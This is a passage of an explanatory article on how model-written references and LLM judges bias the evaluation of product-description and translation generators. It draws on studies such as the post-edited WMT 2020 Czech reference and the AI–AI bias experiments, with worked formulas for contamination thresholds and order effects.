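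These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The Pew detector scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the researchers counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. A human text that a model had edited substantially could pass that threshold and still fall well short of the Etsy study's. The Pew data also run later. The share for .com addresses rose from 5.5% in the first half of 2025 to 9.4% a year later, while the Etsy data contain no listings created after August 2025. Both studies rely on detectors that make mistakes, and the Pew detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed.

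A random test set of 500 references contains about 20 model-made ones if the overall share is 4%, and about 175 if it is 35%. But developers often test on listings from a single shop or a few large sellers, and generated text tends to cluster by seller. In Amazon's *Product listings with gen AI*, the co-owner of a gift business with over a thousand listings describes using the tools to redo the entire catalogue. Nearly every reference from that shop could be model-made, whatever the marketplace average.

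### Why an early date is not enough

Choosing listings from before November 2022 doesn't guarantee human references, because a listing's text can change after it goes online. The gift business rewrote listings that were already online, and Amazon's Enhance My Listing tool regularly suggests new titles and descriptions for live pages. Amazon may also adapt a description to the shopper, for example by adding "gluten-free" for someone who often searches for it, so two people copying the same page could collect different references.

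On Etsy, complete rewrites of old listings seem to have been rare. Frey and Ethayarajh collected the older listings as they appeared in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, and the detector still classed none of the 2,295 in the sample as mostly AI-written. The same may not be true of Amazon, which has different sellers.

The other difficulty is that retailers automated product text long before ChatGPT. The simplest method is a template with gaps, such as "[material] bottle, [capacity] ml, keeps drinks cold [number] hours". A person writes the template once, and a program fills it in for every bottle in the catalogue. Sellers who traded abroad could also machine-translate their listings, so that a program produced the wording of facts a person had supplied.

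Neural networks were writing product descriptions by 2019. That year, *Towards Knowledge-Based Personalized Product Description Generation in E-commerce*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues, described KOBE, a system in use on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace. KOBE was a transformer, the type of network on which today's large language models are based. It used the product's title and facts from a knowledge base to write a description, and could tailor the text to a chosen aspect of the product and kind of shopper.

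A detector trained to recognise modern chatbots may not flag text from a template or a 2019 neural network, so the 0% result for older Etsy listings doesn't prove that people wrote them all. An early date is better evidence that a description is independent of the generator under test. If an archived copy shows that the description was online in 2019, a model released in 2026 can't have written it, though an older program might have.

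## How does a model-made reference distort scores?

A generator's output can resemble a reference because both are good, or because both were written with the same habits. A similarity metric doesn't separate these two causes. Human writers have habits too, but theirs aren't those of any one system in the test. If one of the generators wrote the references, it scores higher because its output resembles its own earlier writing, whatever the quality of the text.

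Suppose a seller had generator B write the page for the steel bottle: "stay refreshed all day with this 750 ml insulated steel bottle". A year later, the shop tests B against generator A. B now writes "stay hydrated all day with this insulated 750 ml steel bottle", and A writes "this 750 ml steel bottle is insulated and keeps drinks cold". The table gives the ROUGE-L scores of both new sentences against B's old text and against a line a person might have written: "750 ml insulated steel bottle keeps drinks cold 24 hours".

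| Reference | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| B's old text | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| The person's text | 0.67 | 0.38 |

When scored against its own old text, B gets its entire advantage from the words "stay", "all", "day" and "with", which give a shopper no information about the bottle.

Real models have recognisable habits of this kind. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) compared passages that several language models had written as source texts for translation tests. For each passage, the researchers used chrF to find the five most similar passages by the same model and the five most similar by another model. Passages by the same model were more alike, even when their topics were entirely different. A generator can therefore have an advantage on references it wrote, even if it never reproduces one.

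### The Czech reference that a machine drafted

The best-documented case comes from the 2020 WMT competition. *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation* (Kloudová, Bojar and Popel, 2021) examines its English-to-Czech test, which consisted of 130 news documents. The organisers commissioned the official reference from a professional agency. They required a translation "from scratch" and prohibited post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft instead of writing a new text. They warned that they could detect post-editing and would reject it. The agency still post-edited the output of ONLINE-B, one of the systems in the competition, and the organisers didn't notice.

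Kloudová and colleagues hired two professional translators to produce new references. They then compared ONLINE-B with CUNI-DocTransformer, the machine system that people had rated highest.

| Translation | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU, agency's reference | BLEU, first new reference | BLEU, second new reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUNI-DocTransformer | 82.8 | 35.88 | 36.50 | 30.17 |
| ONLINE-B | 70.5 | 41.11 | 31.08 | 26.39 |
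| The agency's reference | 85.6 | – | 28.91 | 24.18 |

Against the agency's reference, ONLINE-B scored more than five BLEU points higher than CUNI-DocTransformer, although people clearly preferred CUNI-DocTransformer. Both new references reversed this order. When the first new reference replaced the agency's, CUNI-DocTransformer's score changed by less than a point, while ONLINE-B's fell by ten. Nearly all of the distortion was therefore in the score of ONLINE-B, which had supplied the draft for the agency's reference.

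One of the researchers, Popel, had built CUNI-DocTransformer and so had an interest in the result, but the human ratings in the table come from WMT. The raters compared each translation with the English source and didn't use the reference, so the contamination couldn't affect their ratings. A separate blind evaluation by 18 annotators gave the same order, with 7.39 out of 10 for CUNI-DocTransformer and 5.62 for ONLINE-B.

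The agency's reference was also a good translation. The 18 annotators rated it 8.17, and in WMT's ratings it significantly outperformed every machine system. Scoring against it still ranked two of those systems in the wrong order, so this distortion is different from the ceiling that appears when a generator writes better than its reference.

People rated the agency's text (last row of the table) highest, yet it had the lowest BLEU score against both sets of references. The independent references corrected the comparison between the two machines, but they did not make BLEU a reliable measure of quality in general.

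### How the researchers found the draft

Kloudová and colleagues became suspicious because ONLINE-B had the highest BLEU score of any machine system against the official reference. To check each document, they calculated a difference:

BLEU(ONLINE-B, agency's reference) − BLEU(CUNI-DocTransformer, agency's reference)

A positive difference means the reference is closer to ONLINE-B than to CUNI-DocTransformer. They chose CUNI-DocTransformer for the comparison because it was the better system and, as far as they knew, wasn't available online when the agency did its work, so its output couldn't have been the draft. The difference was positive for 104 of the 130 documents.

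They then read the three documents at each end of the scale. In the three with the highest values, ONLINE-B had translated well and the reference differed from its output by only a few small changes. In the three with the lowest, ONLINE-B had translated badly and they found no trace of editing, possibly because the translator had thrown those drafts away. A second check, which compared the agency's text with ONLINE-B's output and with the two new human translations, put the documents in a similar order.

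Two translators can choose the same words, so similarity alone doesn't prove post-editing. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence. Both ONLINE-B and the reference misspelled the company name "Endeavor Group Holdings" as "Endeavour". When an article mentioned an invitation to a "Taco Tuesday" dinner at someone's mansion, both treated "Taco Tuesday" as the name of a place near the mansion. After the investigation, the agency acknowledged the post-editing.

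Mistakes copied into the reference also affect scores. ONLINE-B gets a match for the misspelling "Endeavour", while a system that spells the name correctly doesn't. Similarly, a generated draft that a seller didn't correct would favour the generator that wrote it.

Editing a draft doesn't necessarily make it more like text that people write independently. In 96 of the 130 documents, the agency's edited version was further from the two new translations than ONLINE-B's raw output was. Kloudová and colleagues suggest that the translator may have made needless changes to hide their use of the draft, or may have improved it with less literal wording.

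### How much contamination reverses a ranking?

In the Czech test, most of the reference set came from one system. A shop's test set is more likely to be a mixture, so the share of contaminated references matters.

Suppose A is the better of two generators, and B wrote some of the references. Let d be A's lead on independent references, and g be B's lead on the references that B wrote. If B wrote a share s of the test set, and the overall score is the average over all references, A's lead is

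(1 − s)d − sg

This is zero when

s = d / (d + g)

Above that share, the test ranks B first. The sum d + g is the total swing in A's lead between the two sets of references. B overtakes A once the contaminated share multiplied by this swing is larger than A's real lead.

With the agency's reference and the first new one, d is 36.50 − 31.08 = 5.42 and g is 41.11 − 35.88 = 5.23. The ranking reverses at 5.42/(5.42 + 5.23), or about 51%. With the second new reference, d is 3.78 and the ranking reverses at about 42%.

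These percentages are only illustrative, because BLEU adds up the matches from all the texts in a test set before calculating the precisions, rather than averaging the texts' scores. A half-contaminated set therefore needn't score halfway between a clean set and a fully contaminated one. The value of g is probably also too low for a set made entirely of post-edits, since the agency seems to have translated some documents from scratch.

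The agency's translator also changed the draft a good deal, whereas many sellers accept theirs with little or no editing. If the references were B's unedited drafts, B might score 95 against them and A only 35. With this assumed gap (g) of 60 points, the ranking flips when about 8% of the references (5.42/65.42) are B's drafts. If A's real lead were one point instead of 5.42, the threshold would be under 2%.

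Only references from B, or from a model that writes like B, count towards s. References from A help A in the same way. If sellers use many different chatbots, some of these effects cancel out, and the share of model-made text in the catalogue overstates the problem. The effects don't cancel out when a marketplace offers every seller the same built-in tool and then tests it against a competitor, because nearly all the model-made references favour that tool.

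### Post-edits from good and bad systems

Post-edited references aren't always worse than independent ones. Popović, Arčan and Lommel (2016), in *Potential and Limits of Using Post-edits as Reference Translations for MT Evaluation*, tested them with two statistical and two rule-based translation systems on about 650 news sentences in English, German and Spanish. Professional translators post-edited and ranked the output of every system, and the researchers scored all four systems against each set of post-edits. The systems are long obsolete, but post-edits of every system's output for the same sentences are unusual.

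| | Statistical 1 | Statistical 2 | Rule-based 1 | Rule-based 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from human rankings | 57.6 | 47.6 | 69.3 | 67.4 |
| BLEU, independent reference | 12.7 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| BLEU, post-edits of Statistical 1 | 41.0 | 25.8 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| BLEU, post-edits of Statistical 2 | 27.8 | 35.4 | 21.2 | 19.7 |
| BLEU, post-edits of Rule-based 1 | 22.4 | 19.4 | 46.6 | 25.9 |
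| BLEU, post-edits of Rule-based 2 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 28.8 | 41.3 |

Every system came first when the references were its own corrected output. With post-edits of Statistical 2, the worst system, BLEU's correlation with the human scores was −0.99, an almost complete reversal. With post-edits of the two rule-based systems, which people preferred, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.77. With the independent reference, BLEU's correlation was only −0.15, but that of a version of chrF was 0.93. With only four systems, a change in one score can shift the correlation a great deal, so only the large differences mean much.

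Popović and colleagues concluded that post-edited output from a high-quality system can serve as a reference, preferably if that system isn't among those being compared. The correlations alone are weak support for this, because they include the system that supplied the draft. When the best system supplies the draft, the reference unfairly raises the score of the system that should rank first anyway, so the ranking looks right.

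A fairer check is to compare only systems of a different type from the one that supplied the draft. Statistical 1 scored higher than Statistical 2 against both sets of rule-based post-edits, and Rule-based 1 scored higher than Rule-based 2 against both sets of statistical post-edits. People ranked both pairs the same way. The sample is small, but it supports the idea that a post-edit can be a fair reference for comparing two systems that are equally unrelated to it.

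Comparing systems is less fair if one of them is of the same type as the system whose output became the reference. When the references were post-edits of Statistical 1's output, the other statistical system scored higher than both rule-based ones, although people had ranked it last. Post-edits from two systems of the same type differed by about 35% of their words, compared with about 42% for systems of different types and 70% for a post-edit and the independent reference.

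The table also gives a much lower value for the share that flips a ranking. Rule-based 1 led Statistical 2 by 0.6 BLEU points on the independent reference and trailed it by 14.2 on Statistical 2's post-edits, so the threshold is 0.6/14.8, or about 4%. With chrF scores, the threshold for the same pair is about 23%. In a second experiment with film subtitles, the BLEU threshold was about 26% for a system translating from English and a weaker one translating from German. The Czech figure of 51% is therefore at the high end. A lead of 0.6 points may well be due to chance in a test of this size, but developers often choose between generators whose scores are about that close.

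### References from a third system

The 2016 study had too few systems to show how often third-party references put two competitors in the wrong order. Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023), in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, tested this with 13 or 14 systems in each of three language pairs from WMT's 2021 competition. To compare two systems, they picked each reference at random from the other systems' translations, using only those in which human annotators had found no errors. They then measured pairwise accuracy, the percentage of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do (guessing would give 50%).

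| Average pairwise accuracy | News, human references | News, machine references | TED talks, human references | TED talks, machine references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 73.8% | 64.7% | 71.4% | 53.2% |
| COMET | 69.3% | 68.5% | 76.8% | 68.0% |

Neither A nor B had supplied the references, so neither gained from matching its own text. But the references still had the habits of the systems that wrote them, and either A or B may have shared more of them by chance. For any one pair of systems, this can add points to the better one or the worse one, and the tester usually can't tell which. Over many pairs, these errors make the metric less accurate without predictably favouring any party.

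For English-to-German TED talks, BLEU's pairwise accuracy fell from 66.7% with human references to 35.9% with machine references. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the worse system usually got the higher score. For Chinese to English, accuracy hardly changed. The machine references tended to be more literal than the human ones, which would favor systems that translate literally, but the study doesn't establish that this caused the German result. Pairwise accuracy also varies a lot by chance.

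The annotators found no errors in the machine references, yet these references disrupted BLEU's rankings more than typos and most other deliberate damage disrupted the metrics that Kim and colleagues tested. The comparison is loose because the studies used different systems and metrics, but shared habits don't average out the way random damage does.

COMET lost much less accuracy than BLEU on news. This may be because COMET was trained on human ratings, but the two metrics differ in almost every respect. To test the effect of such training, Vamvas and colleagues trained a copy of Prism, a metric based on a translation model, on human ratings. On news, both versions were about 77% accurate with human references. With machine references, the original fell to 64.0% and the trained copy to 67.9%. Training on ratings seems to help, although it prevented less than a third of the loss.

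Vamvas and colleagues advise against post-edited references and recommend trained metrics if a tester can't rule out that a machine wrote the references. This advice is sensible for translation, but their experiment never used references written by either of the two systems being compared, so it doesn't show that the trained metric COMET is reliable when one of them wrote the references. Nearly all the systems also used the same type of network and similar training data.

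### Model-made references at WMT in 2026

For WMT's 2026 competition, Kanojia and colleagues built references for 16 language pairs from machine output. Seven models translated each document under various prompts, three reference-free metrics scored the results, and a program selected one translation. GPT-5.5 post-edited a small number of the selections.

Some of the documents also had a human translation made from scratch. The researchers ranked 30 systems by chrF against each set of references, and the two rankings agreed about equally well with human judgement, with a Kendall's tau of 0.83 for the machine references and 0.82 for the human ones. This is stronger evidence for model-made references than the 2016 study provides, because the systems are current and there are many more of them.

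But a good overall ranking can hide a large error about one system. GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the reference set, had the highest chrF score against those references, while people ranked it eighth. Kanojia and colleagues treat this as an example of circularity, which means judging a model by a standard derived from that model. They don't report how chrF ranks GPT-5.5 against human references alone, so some of the gap may have another cause. A developer who used chrF with these references to choose the best system would have picked the wrong one, even though tau was high.

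### References from an older system

A model that nobody plans to use again can also contaminate a reference. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Amazon's translation services, where people had post-edited the output of earlier systems and the company wanted to improve a newer model. Across about 24,000 English-to-Hindi segments, 55.3% of the post-edits were closer to the old system's draft, 23.7% were closer to the new model's translation, and the rest were equally close to both.

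The researchers trained the new model in several ways, the simplest of which was to have it imitate the post-edits. Their own method, StalePO, uses the post-edits to teach the model which faults to avoid, but not as targets. They tested the resulting models on 5,000 segments, with the post-edits as references. They also had a language model from a different family check each translation for seven kinds of fault.

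| Model | BLEU | COMET | Change in the share of segments passing every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.41 | 83.59 | – |
| Trained to imitate the post-edits | 45.82 | 83.65 | +1.8 points |
| Trained with StalePO | 36.37 | 82.86 | +14.9 points |

StalePO had the largest gain in quality of the seven training methods, but the lowest scores on BLEU, chrF and COMET. Professional translators found a gain of 13.8 points on a smaller set, so the result doesn't depend only on the language model's judgement. The result also weakens the case for relying on a trained metric such as COMET.

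There are other possible explanations besides the reuse of old drafts. The company's style guide asks for everyday words, such as the English "enter" in Hindi script, but the post-edits often use a formal Hindi word, so StalePO's adherence to the guide lowers its scores. Its failure rate on the accuracy check was also 5.4 points higher than the untrained model's, which may explain some of its low scores. The imitating model also had an advantage because it learned from the same kind of text as the references, as a generator trained on a shop's own listings would.

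### Open-ended text

A translator has to express what the source sentence means, but a writer of product descriptions also chooses which facts to include, their order and the sales message. In this respect, experiments on open-ended text are closer to product descriptions than translation experiments are, although they don't use sellers' text.

The results in *BLEUBERI* are encouraging. The paper scored 889 pairs of chatbot answers, for which users had stated a preference, against references written by newer models. With a single reference from a strong model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU gave the preferred answer the higher score more than 72% of the time, and with five references this rose to 74.2%. With a reference from a very small model, the figure was only 60.9%, lower than the 65.1% that comes from always choosing the longer answer. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, another strong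 model, gave only 69.5%, probably because they were about 4.5 times as long as the answers.

So even simple word matching can detect quality in open-ended text when a capable outside model writes the references. This doesn't conflict with the Czech case, because the answers came from older models than the references did, and the experiment wasn't designed to measure how a model scores against its own text.

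*Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) found that a model scored higher when the pool of references included its own. The test has 50 questions in Khmer, the official language of Cambodia, each requiring an answer of several sentences. Nine models from different families wrote 18,274 references, an average of 365 per question. The score combines keyword rules with measures of how common the answer's short character sequences are among the references. When scoring a model, the researchers leave out the references it wrote but keep those from other models in the same family.

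The model rankings barely depended on the choice of references, with correlations of at least 0.95 between reference sets. The rankings also had a correlation of 0.94 with a native speaker's ratings. But when Loem and colleagues compared the strongest models' answers to the same question, the score favored the answer that the native speaker preferred little more often than chance. A large and varied pool of references can thus be used to rank models well even if it can't be used to judge individual texts.

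A model can also score higher when the references come from the model it learned from. Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, trained a small open model on advice for students going abroad, all of it written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. On 50 new prompts, training raised the model's similarity to Gemini's answers by 0.063 on BERTScore, a metric that compares word vectors. Yet a language model judging the answers blind preferred the untrained version on 46% of prompts and the trained one on 18%. A check against outside sources found four confident factual errors in the trained model's answers and none in the untrained model's answers to the same prompts. All four errors were already in Gemini's training answers. The test was small and used a single judge, but the similarity scores and quality judgements clearly conflicted.

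### What carries over to product text

The mechanism should carry over, because it depends only on a generator repeating certain patterns and a metric counting them. The size of the effect is less certain.

Independent product descriptions tend to share few words. In *Probing Product Description Generation via Posterior Distillation* (2021), the best generator of clothing and shoe descriptions had a ROUGE-L score of 20.41 out of 100 against its references, and KOBE, the model from Taobao, had 19.07. The scores for eBay's titles were around three times as high, probably because titles consist mostly of names and attributes. When most acceptable descriptions share so few words with the reference, a generator that matches the reference's phrasing and choice of facts can score much higher.

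The two clothing generators differ by 1.34 ROUGE-L points. The formula for the share of contaminated references that flips a ranking fits ROUGE-L better than BLEU, because ROUGE-L is usually an average over individual texts. If some of the references were the weaker generator's own unedited drafts, and that generator led by 60 points on them, the ranking would flip at about 2% contamination, or 11 references in a test of 500. If it led by only 10 points, the ranking would flip at about 12%, or 59 references.

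The smaller lead is plausible in some shops. Most generators choose their words partly at random, so the same model can describe the same bottle differently each time. The seller may have given the tool a photograph and a few keywords, while the test uses the full product record. The shop may also have changed the instructions since then. But a tool with fixed instructions and little randomness could produce nearly the same text again. No published study appears to have measured this lead for product descriptions, but a shop that has kept its tool's old drafts could measure it by rerunning the tool on the same products and comparing the new texts with the drafts.

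## What if the seller's text is the rival in a comparison?

When a judge picks the better of the seller's text and the generator's, the generator gains nothing from repeating its old phrasing. The result still depends on who wrote the seller's text, because beating "human" copy means little if a chatbot wrote it. And if the judge is a language model that tends to pick text written in a language model's style, a generator can win without describing the product any better.

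Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested for such a preference on product text in *AI–AI bias*. They were mainly interested in AI assistants that choose products for people, but a shop uses much the same set-up when it has an LLM judge compare a new generator's text with its sellers' text.

### 109 products and five models

The researchers copied the descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site. Five models then wrote a new description of each product: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. According to an earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the instruction asked for an advertising description and added "Make it attractive to buyers".

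The same five models also acted as selectors. Each selector received the seller's text and one model's text about the same product, and had to recommend one. It received every pair twice, once in each order. Human judges also chose between the seller's text and text by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, without knowing who had written what. The ranges in the table come from a reanalysis by Żatuchin (2026), *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*.

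| Writer of the new description | Chosen by models, overall | Lowest and highest selector | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89% | 77% and 95% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 55% and 76% | 29% |

Every model preferred GPT-4's text to the sellers', while people preferred the sellers'. The gap between models and people was narrower for abstracts of scientific papers, where models chose GPT-4's version 78% of the time and people 61%, and for film plot summaries, where the figures were 70% and 58%.

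Exaggeration might explain some of the models' choices. In early trials, models asked to attract buyers wrote descriptions that were overstated compared with the sellers'. For the 2024 version, the researchers therefore also tried a plainer instruction, which asked only for a product listing and withheld the seller's title. GPT-4 still chose its own text 87% of the time, down from 88%, but the rate at which Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4's text fell from 89% to 79%.

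Length is harder to rule out. The models' abstracts were two to three times as long as the scientists' until the researchers added a limit. Laurito and colleagues describe no such limit for products. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that four LLM judges chose the longer of two news summaries in 74% of decided pairs. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, that share fell to 57%. If the generated product descriptions were longer than the sellers', the models may have preferred them partly for their length.

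### Both descriptions start from the seller's claims

GPT-4 first reduced each seller's description to a list of features, leaving out the sales language. The generators wrote from that list and the product's title, without seeing the seller's sentences. The study used the list for two reasons, according to its public code repository, *ai-ai-bias*, by the user lauritowal. Early versions gave the models only the title, so their descriptions had different features from the sellers'. Giving them the full description would have let the seller's prose influence theirs.

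Both texts contain roughly the same facts, so a selector's choice mostly reflects how each text presents them. But the generated text depends on the text it competes with. If the seller of the steel bottle typed "hot" instead of "cold", GPT-4 would put "hot" in the feature list and the generators would repeat it. The selector would see the same false claim in both texts and have no reason to mark down either. If the seller left out the bottle's capacity, both texts would omit it.

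A high win rate in this design is therefore not evidence that a generator is more accurate than the seller. The win rate may also understate how well a good generator could do in a shop that has the manufacturer's record, because there it could correct errors and fill gaps in the seller's text.

GPT-4 also chose the details given to all five generators. If GPT-4 as a selector tends to choose descriptions built around the details it would have picked, it will favour the generated ones no matter who wrote the sentences. The experiment can't separate this effect from a preference for model-written prose.

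### Who wrote the listings?

Laurito and colleagues attribute the human-written product text to "the user-base of an e-commerce site". They don't name the site or say when they copied the listings. Notes in the code repository that were current on 2 December 2023 already describe a store of human descriptions, so the researchers had probably collected most of the listings by then.

That was a year after ChatGPT's release, and Amazon had introduced its listing tools earlier in 2023. Few sellers had much time to adopt such tools, so most of the 109 descriptions were probably written without a chatbot. But this is an inference from the date, and the study's account of its data doesn't rule out that a chatbot wrote some of them.

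A published exchange considered whether amateurs or experts had written the sellers' text, but neither side raised the possibility that a model had written some of it. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, suggested that amateur writers' text may simply be less polished than a model's, and asked for a comparison with text by experts. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that the product descriptions were typically expert work already, since sellers often hire professionals to write them. Many sellers do, but that doesn't establish who wrote these particular listings.

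### What mislabelled listings do to the result

Suppose that a model did write some of the supposedly human texts. Let w be the rate at which a judge chooses the generator's text over text that a person really wrote, and let p be the share of the "human" texts that a model wrote. If the judge has no preference between two model-written texts, those pairs split evenly, and the tester observes a rate of

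(1 − p)w + 0.5p

| Share of listings a model wrote | Observed, if the true rate is 90% | Observed, if it is 50% | Observed, if it is 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 50% | 36% |
| 4% | 88% | 50% | 37% |
| 20% | 82% | 50% | 39% |
| 35% | 76% | 50% | 41% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 43% |

Mislabelling pulls every rate towards 50% but never past it, so it can hide a preference for either side but can't create one. It also narrows the gap between models and people, because both sets of judges see the same mislabelled pairs. A true gap of 54 points appears as 43 when a model wrote 20% of the listings. If a model wrote some of the product listings that Laurito and colleagues used, the real difference between the models' preference and people's was larger than the one they reported.

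The formula also limits how many listings a model could have written. Even if a selector chose the generator's text over every human-written listing, it would choose that text in only half of the mislabelled pairs, so the observed rate couldn't exceed 1 − 0.5p. One selector chose GPT-4's text 95% of the time, which implies that p was at most 10%, or about 11 of the 109 listings. With so few products, sampling error could raise that limit to nearly 20%.

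All of this assumes the even split, which fails when the hidden writer and the generator under test aren't equally appealing to the judge. The study's own results show that models differ a great deal in this respect, since GPT-4's descriptions beat the sellers' far more often than GPT-3.5's did. If r is the rate at which the generator's text beats the hidden model's, the observed rate becomes

(1 − p)w + pr

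This differs from the true rate by p(r − w), so mislabelling overstates the generator's success whenever the generator beats the hidden model more often than it beats people.

The two win rates give a rough value for r. GPT-4's text beat the sellers' text with odds of about 8 to 1, and GPT-3.5's text beat it with odds of about 2 to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of predicting one pairing from others, the odds for GPT-4 against GPT-3.5 are the ratio of those two odds, or about 4 to 1. GPT-4's text should therefore beat GPT-3.5's about 81% of the time.

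Now suppose that a judge has no preference between GPT-4's text and a person's, and that GPT-3.5 wrote 20% of the listings. GPT-4's text would win 56% of all comparisons, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the judge prefers it to human text. If GPT-3.5 were under test instead and GPT-4 had written 20% of the listings, a judge with no preference between GPT-3.5's text and a person's would choose GPT-3.5's only 44% of the time. The "human" text would seem better because GPT-4, the stronger model, wrote some of it.

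A shop is probably in the first of these situations if it compares a new generator with listings its sellers drafted using an older tool. Part of the new generator's lead over "human" copy would then be a lead over the older tool.

### The human judges

Laurito and colleagues accept that model-written text might be better presented, in which case choosing it would not be a bias. They reason that people would notice better presentation too, so they count as bias only the extent to which models favour the text more than people do.

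They recruited only 13 research assistants as human judges, through an online job board, with six judging each kind of text, and call the results preliminary. The 2024 version gives counts for the product comparison with GPT-4. In 214 choices, people picked GPT-4's text 59 times (28%) and the seller's 138 times, and had no preference 17 times. The published article gives 36% for GPT-4's text.

People could also decline to choose, whereas the models' rates leave out answers without a choice. In the 2024 counts, people chose GPT-3.5's text in 94 of 322 responses (29%), or in 34% of the responses that stated a preference. Excluding the responses without a preference therefore accounts for only a few points of the 37-point gap.

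Six judges who make 200 choices between them provide much less information than 200 people who make one each, because a judge who dislikes advertising language will dislike it in every pair. If the six judges' individual rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval around their average would be about 16 points either way. The models chose GPT-4's text 53 points more often than the judges did, so the small sample is unlikely to have produced the whole gap by chance. The sample is weaker evidence about shoppers in general, who may differ from research assistants in ways that a larger group of research assistants would not reveal.

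Generated text does better when judged by shoppers' behaviour. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment in which a retailer added AI-generated content to sellers' descriptions. Shoppers who opened these product pages placed 1.1% more orders than those who saw the original descriptions, and the conversion rate rose by 1.3%. But the retailer kept the sellers' text, and some of the originals were very short or missing, so the result is compatible with people preferring a seller's full description to a model's rewrite of the same facts.

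Yu also questioned whether the models were responding to authorship. They were never told who wrote each text, so they may have been reacting to stylistic features that current models share. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this is possible, but argue that the choice would still be mistaken, because prose style is no evidence that a product is better. Either explanation inflates the generator's win rate, so the distinction hardly matters for testing generators.

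### A shared preference, or one for its own text?

If each model mainly preferred its own writing, a shop could avoid the problem by choosing a judge from a different company. The experiment can test this, because the same five models wrote and selected. Żatuchin rebuilt the results for products, abstracts and films from the study's public counts, which cover 21,828 valid choices, and arranged them in three grids with a row for each writer and a column for each selector. The analysis treats each cell of a grid as a sum:

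share choosing the model's text = average + writer effect + selector effect + γ (if writer and selector are the same) + noise

The writer effect measures how attractive a model's text is to every selector, and the selector effect measures how much a selector favours model-written text in general. With both accounted for, γ (gamma) measures any extra preference a model has for its own text. In a complete grid, γ equals the average of the five cells in which a model judged its own text minus the average of the other twenty.

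For products, these averages were 0.788 and 0.775, so γ was 0.013. It was −0.010 for abstracts and 0.054 for films. Over all three, γ was 0.019, or about two percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. To test whether chance could explain this, Żatuchin recalculated γ for all 120 possible assignments of the selectors' labels. It was at least as large in 17 of them, so the data don't show a preference for a model's own text.

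Żatuchin used the cell as the unit of analysis because the cells varied about four times as much as chance in the individual choices would produce, and one cell moved by 16 points between runs of the same test. This is the safer option. Treating every choice as independent would have led to the opposite conclusion, with a pooled effect almost four standard errors from zero.

The shared preference was far larger than any preference for a model's own text. The model that wrote the text favoured it more than the other judges did in only 4 of the 15 rows. A judge from another company would therefore have favoured GPT-4's product descriptions too. But the preference doesn't extend to every kind of writing. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that models choosing between unlabelled literary passages picked the AI-written one 49.5% of the time.

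Żatuchin also calculated how small an own-model preference the design could have detected. In the pooled data, it had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point preference and an 80% chance of detecting a 3.4-point one. For products alone, the preference had to reach 4.5 points for an 80% chance of detection. The study could therefore easily have missed an effect of two or three points. That is small compared with a 53-point gap between models and people, but it could change which of two nearly equal generators wins a comparison if one of them is also the judge.

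The design could not show whether models favour text from the same company's models, because only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared a maker, which left two relevant cells in each grid. It also could not isolate the effect of GPT-4's choice of product details, because that would raise GPT-4's preference for all five writers and so count as a selector effect. The result covers only five models from 2024 or earlier, and experiments with other tasks and newer judges have found self-preference in some models.

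Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. The counts behind the analysis are public, so others can check it.

### Choices that depend on order

If a selector sees a pair of texts in both orders and picks the first text each time, or the second each time, position has decided the choice and each text gets one win. In each run, one selector judged one writer's texts, and position was recorded for 27 of the runs. Żatuchin found that order decided between 8% and 84% of the items in these 27 runs, with a median of 40%.

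Showing each pair in both orders keeps this kind of order bias from favouring one side, but the bias still pulls the win rate toward 50%, as mislabelled references do. If order decides a share q of the items, and the generator wins a share c of the rest, the observed rate is (1 − q)c + 0.5q. In an example from Laurito and colleagues, order decides 80% of the items and model-written text wins 90% of the others, so the overall rate is 58%. If order decided the median share of 40%, the same preference would produce a rate of 74%.

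The order in which texts are shown can also create a false difference between writers. Position determined Llama 3.1 70B's choice in 72% of the pairs that contained its own product descriptions, but in only 26% of those with other models' descriptions. In the raw shares, it chose its own text almost 20 points less often than the others'. Among the items it decided the same way in both orders, it chose its own text 2 points more often.

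The order of the answers still influences more recent judges, though some much less than others. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Among three newer reasoning models, it was 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least 0.05 for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Order can still influence a judge with a value near zero, if position leads it to choose the first answer in some pairs and the second in equally many others.

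Randomness doesn't explain most of these reversals. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) compared the effects of swapping the order and repeating an identical request on models that judge edited images. For one judge, Qwen3.5, swapping reversed 60.9% of verdicts and repeating reversed 10.5%.

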